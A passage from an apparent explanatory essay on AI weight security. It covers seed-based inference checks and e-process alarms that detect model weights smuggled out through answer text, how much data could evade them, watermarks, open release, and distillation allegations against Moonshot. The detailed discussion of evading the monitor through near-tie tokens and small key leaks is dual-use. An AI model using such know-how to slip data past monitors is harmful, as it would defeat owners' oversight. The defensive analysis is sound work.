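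*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for this. Like Karvonen and colleagues' test of providers, it uses the recorded seed to repeat the model's random choices. Suppose M gives "big" a probability of 60 per cent and "large" 40 per cent, and the seed produces the random number 0.73. Numbers up to 0.60 select "big" and higher numbers select "large", so an honest server should write "large", and something is wrong if it wrote "big".

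Rounding differences between chips complicate this. If the random number were 0.601, a tiny error could honestly change the word. The check therefore estimates how likely each mismatch is to come from rounding, and it works as follows:

1. A separate gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server picks some of the answers at random and runs M on them again with the same seeds.
3. The server labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous. A dangerous token is one that rounding probably can't explain and that M also ranked low among its options.
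4. Security staff investigate when there are too many mismatches.

The check takes less server time than writing the answers did, because the server can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. Checking a sample is also enough. A terabyte of text is about 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1 per cent of them carried hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would catch about a thousand of them.

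Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on 500 real prompts with four models of 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, hidden data that escaped the check could make up less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers. At that rate, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. That share is an upper limit, calculated from all the tokens that the check would let through, and a real thief would probably get less out.

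The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 in 100 in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in the main text. If these rates are per token, as the labels are, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would set off an alarm at 1 in 10,000, and nearly all would at 1 in 100.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The answers are the only way out. The thief can't carry off a disk, use a developer's laptop or send signals through the timing of replies.
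- The checking server is honest, and nobody can alter the logs.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- Every outgoing message matches an incoming prompt.

The researchers assume the thief can write the prompts and choose the seeds, which is realistic because anyone can open an account. But they don't know how much more data could escape if the thief searched for prompts that produce many close calls.

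### An alarm that can run for years

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows how hard the labels are to use. It turned the 2025 method into an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token. In all four models tested, the alarm missed every attack by a thief who doesn't know the seeds and picks only among M's most likely words, because likely words count as suspicious but never as dangerous. It also went off on every stream of honest answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the labels into an alarm. Still, a 200-fold slowdown is worth much less if false alarms lead staff to ignore the warnings.

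Their own test, an e-process, works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. In a simplified version, suppose 10 per cent of honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer without one. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. If hidden data raises the share of answers with a mismatch to 40 per cent, the score typically passes 200 after about 19 answers, which triggers the alarm.

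The chance that honest traffic ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, no matter how long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring the honest rate raises the limit to 1 per cent. This limit holds only while customers' prompts and the server's software stay similar to those used in the measurement, so A would have to recalibrate after a major update.

The new test caught the thief who didn't know the seeds in every trial, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged honest traffic. A thief who knows the seeds is harder to catch, because they can deviate only where two words nearly tie, and rounding errors are common there anyway. The test always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on one Qwen model, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers on another, because that model's honest answers varied more.

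At 0.030 bits per token, a thief who controlled an entire service sending a terabyte a day would need nearly three years to smuggle out M, or about four months for the version with 1 bit per weight. That may give A time to replace M with a better model first. But a 256-bit decryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens, and F would need only those answers if it already had an encrypted copy of M and the server held the key in readable form. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that checks of this kind can reduce the leak but never eliminate it, because a server has to answer its customers.

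Brown and colleagues favour a different defence for use after a theft, which is to hide a mark in the weights that the owner can recognise later. They found that such marks require few resources and are fairly robust. If A put a different mark in each copy it supplied, the mark in F's copy might show whether the leak was at C, D or E. A would have to obtain F's copy first, so the marks can't help it find copies it doesn't know about.

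### Open release

A developer can also give up exclusivity on purpose. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Liu explains in the CNN report *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that anyone can download K3, modify it and run it on their own servers for free.

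Once a developer has released weights this way, nobody can count the copies or recall them. If F posted M online, A would be in the same position without having chosen it. The two cases differ legally because Moonshot permits people to download K3, whereas downloads of M would be unauthorized.

### Training on another model's answers

The other way to lose exclusivity without theft of the file is distillation, training one model on another's answers. F could buy access to M, ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the replies. The new model would have different weights but many of M's abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. At 2 kilobytes each, these would total about 7 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of the size of M. Outflow limits can't prevent distillation, because A sells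 the answers.

Distillation is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. The disputes are about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Anthropic's head of policy accused Moonshot of "IP theft and industrial espionage". Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, had already denied distillation to Chinese state media that Monday.

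Most analysts CNN consulted found the accusation unlikely. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said the newest American models had been available too briefly before K3's launch for Moonshot to train on them. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence. The timing is a good objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but a weaker one to the claim that it used some of them, since a company can add another model's answers in the last weeks of training.

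China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence", in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If true, that makes American outrage less convincing, but it doesn't rebut the charge against Moonshot.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the allegation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and accused five other Chinese companies of similar campaigns. The alleged methods included using middlemen who disguise where requests come from and sharing subscriptions among teams of developers. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson,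 urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

At least one passage of the advisory can't be right as written. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those models weren't released until August and September 2025. The mistake is a reason to check the advisory's details before relying on them, though it doesn't clear Moonshot.

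Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. This fits the allegation, but Anthropic is also the accuser. The best evidence would be Anthropic's account logs and Moonshot's training data, and each company has a reason to keep its own private. K3's weights are public, so outsiders can compare its answers with Claude's, but models with similar training data can also give similar answers.

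### What a register of weights could record

A register couldn't guarantee that its list of copies was complete. If it showed eight copies of M, the true number would be eight or more. It could still be useful for facts that people have a reason to declare. An entry for M might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of M and its compressed versions | Recognising an unaltered copy |
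| Declared copies | One at C, five at D, one at E, and A's backup | Telling inspectors which sites to check |
| Keyholders | Three managers at A, any two of whom can decrypt the backup | Finding out who could have released M |
| Licences | E may run M until 2028 but may not pass it on | Warning a buyer before it pays E for a copy |
| Earlier versions | Hashes of M's checkpoints, from March onwards | Showing who had M first |

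The sites and keyholders would have to stay confidential because those details would help a thief, but the licences could be public. If E offered M to an innocent company, the company could then look up the entry and see that E had no right to sell. A buyer who went ahead anyway would have trouble claiming good faith.

A register could also settle disputes over exclusive licences. If A sold each of two companies the sole right to offer M in Japan, the law could give the right to whichever registered first, much as recording laws often decide between Tom and Ruth when Mary sells the same field twice. Only one company can hold an exclusive right, even though both can have the file, so a register entry could confer title to the right, as a land register does for land. The winner would still need a court to stop the other company from using its own copy.

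The register could date A's checkpoints, as a public log would, in A's dispute with F over who trained M. If A's entries begin in March and F's begin in November, A has the stronger claim.

But the dates could mislead. If A registered nothing and F stole a checkpoint in May, F could register it in June and appear to have been first. The earliest entry should therefore create a presumption that other evidence can overturn. A could overturn it by producing checkpoints older than F's and having an expert re-run the training between them, starting from the initial random weights. F could not do the same because it would have no earlier checkpoints.
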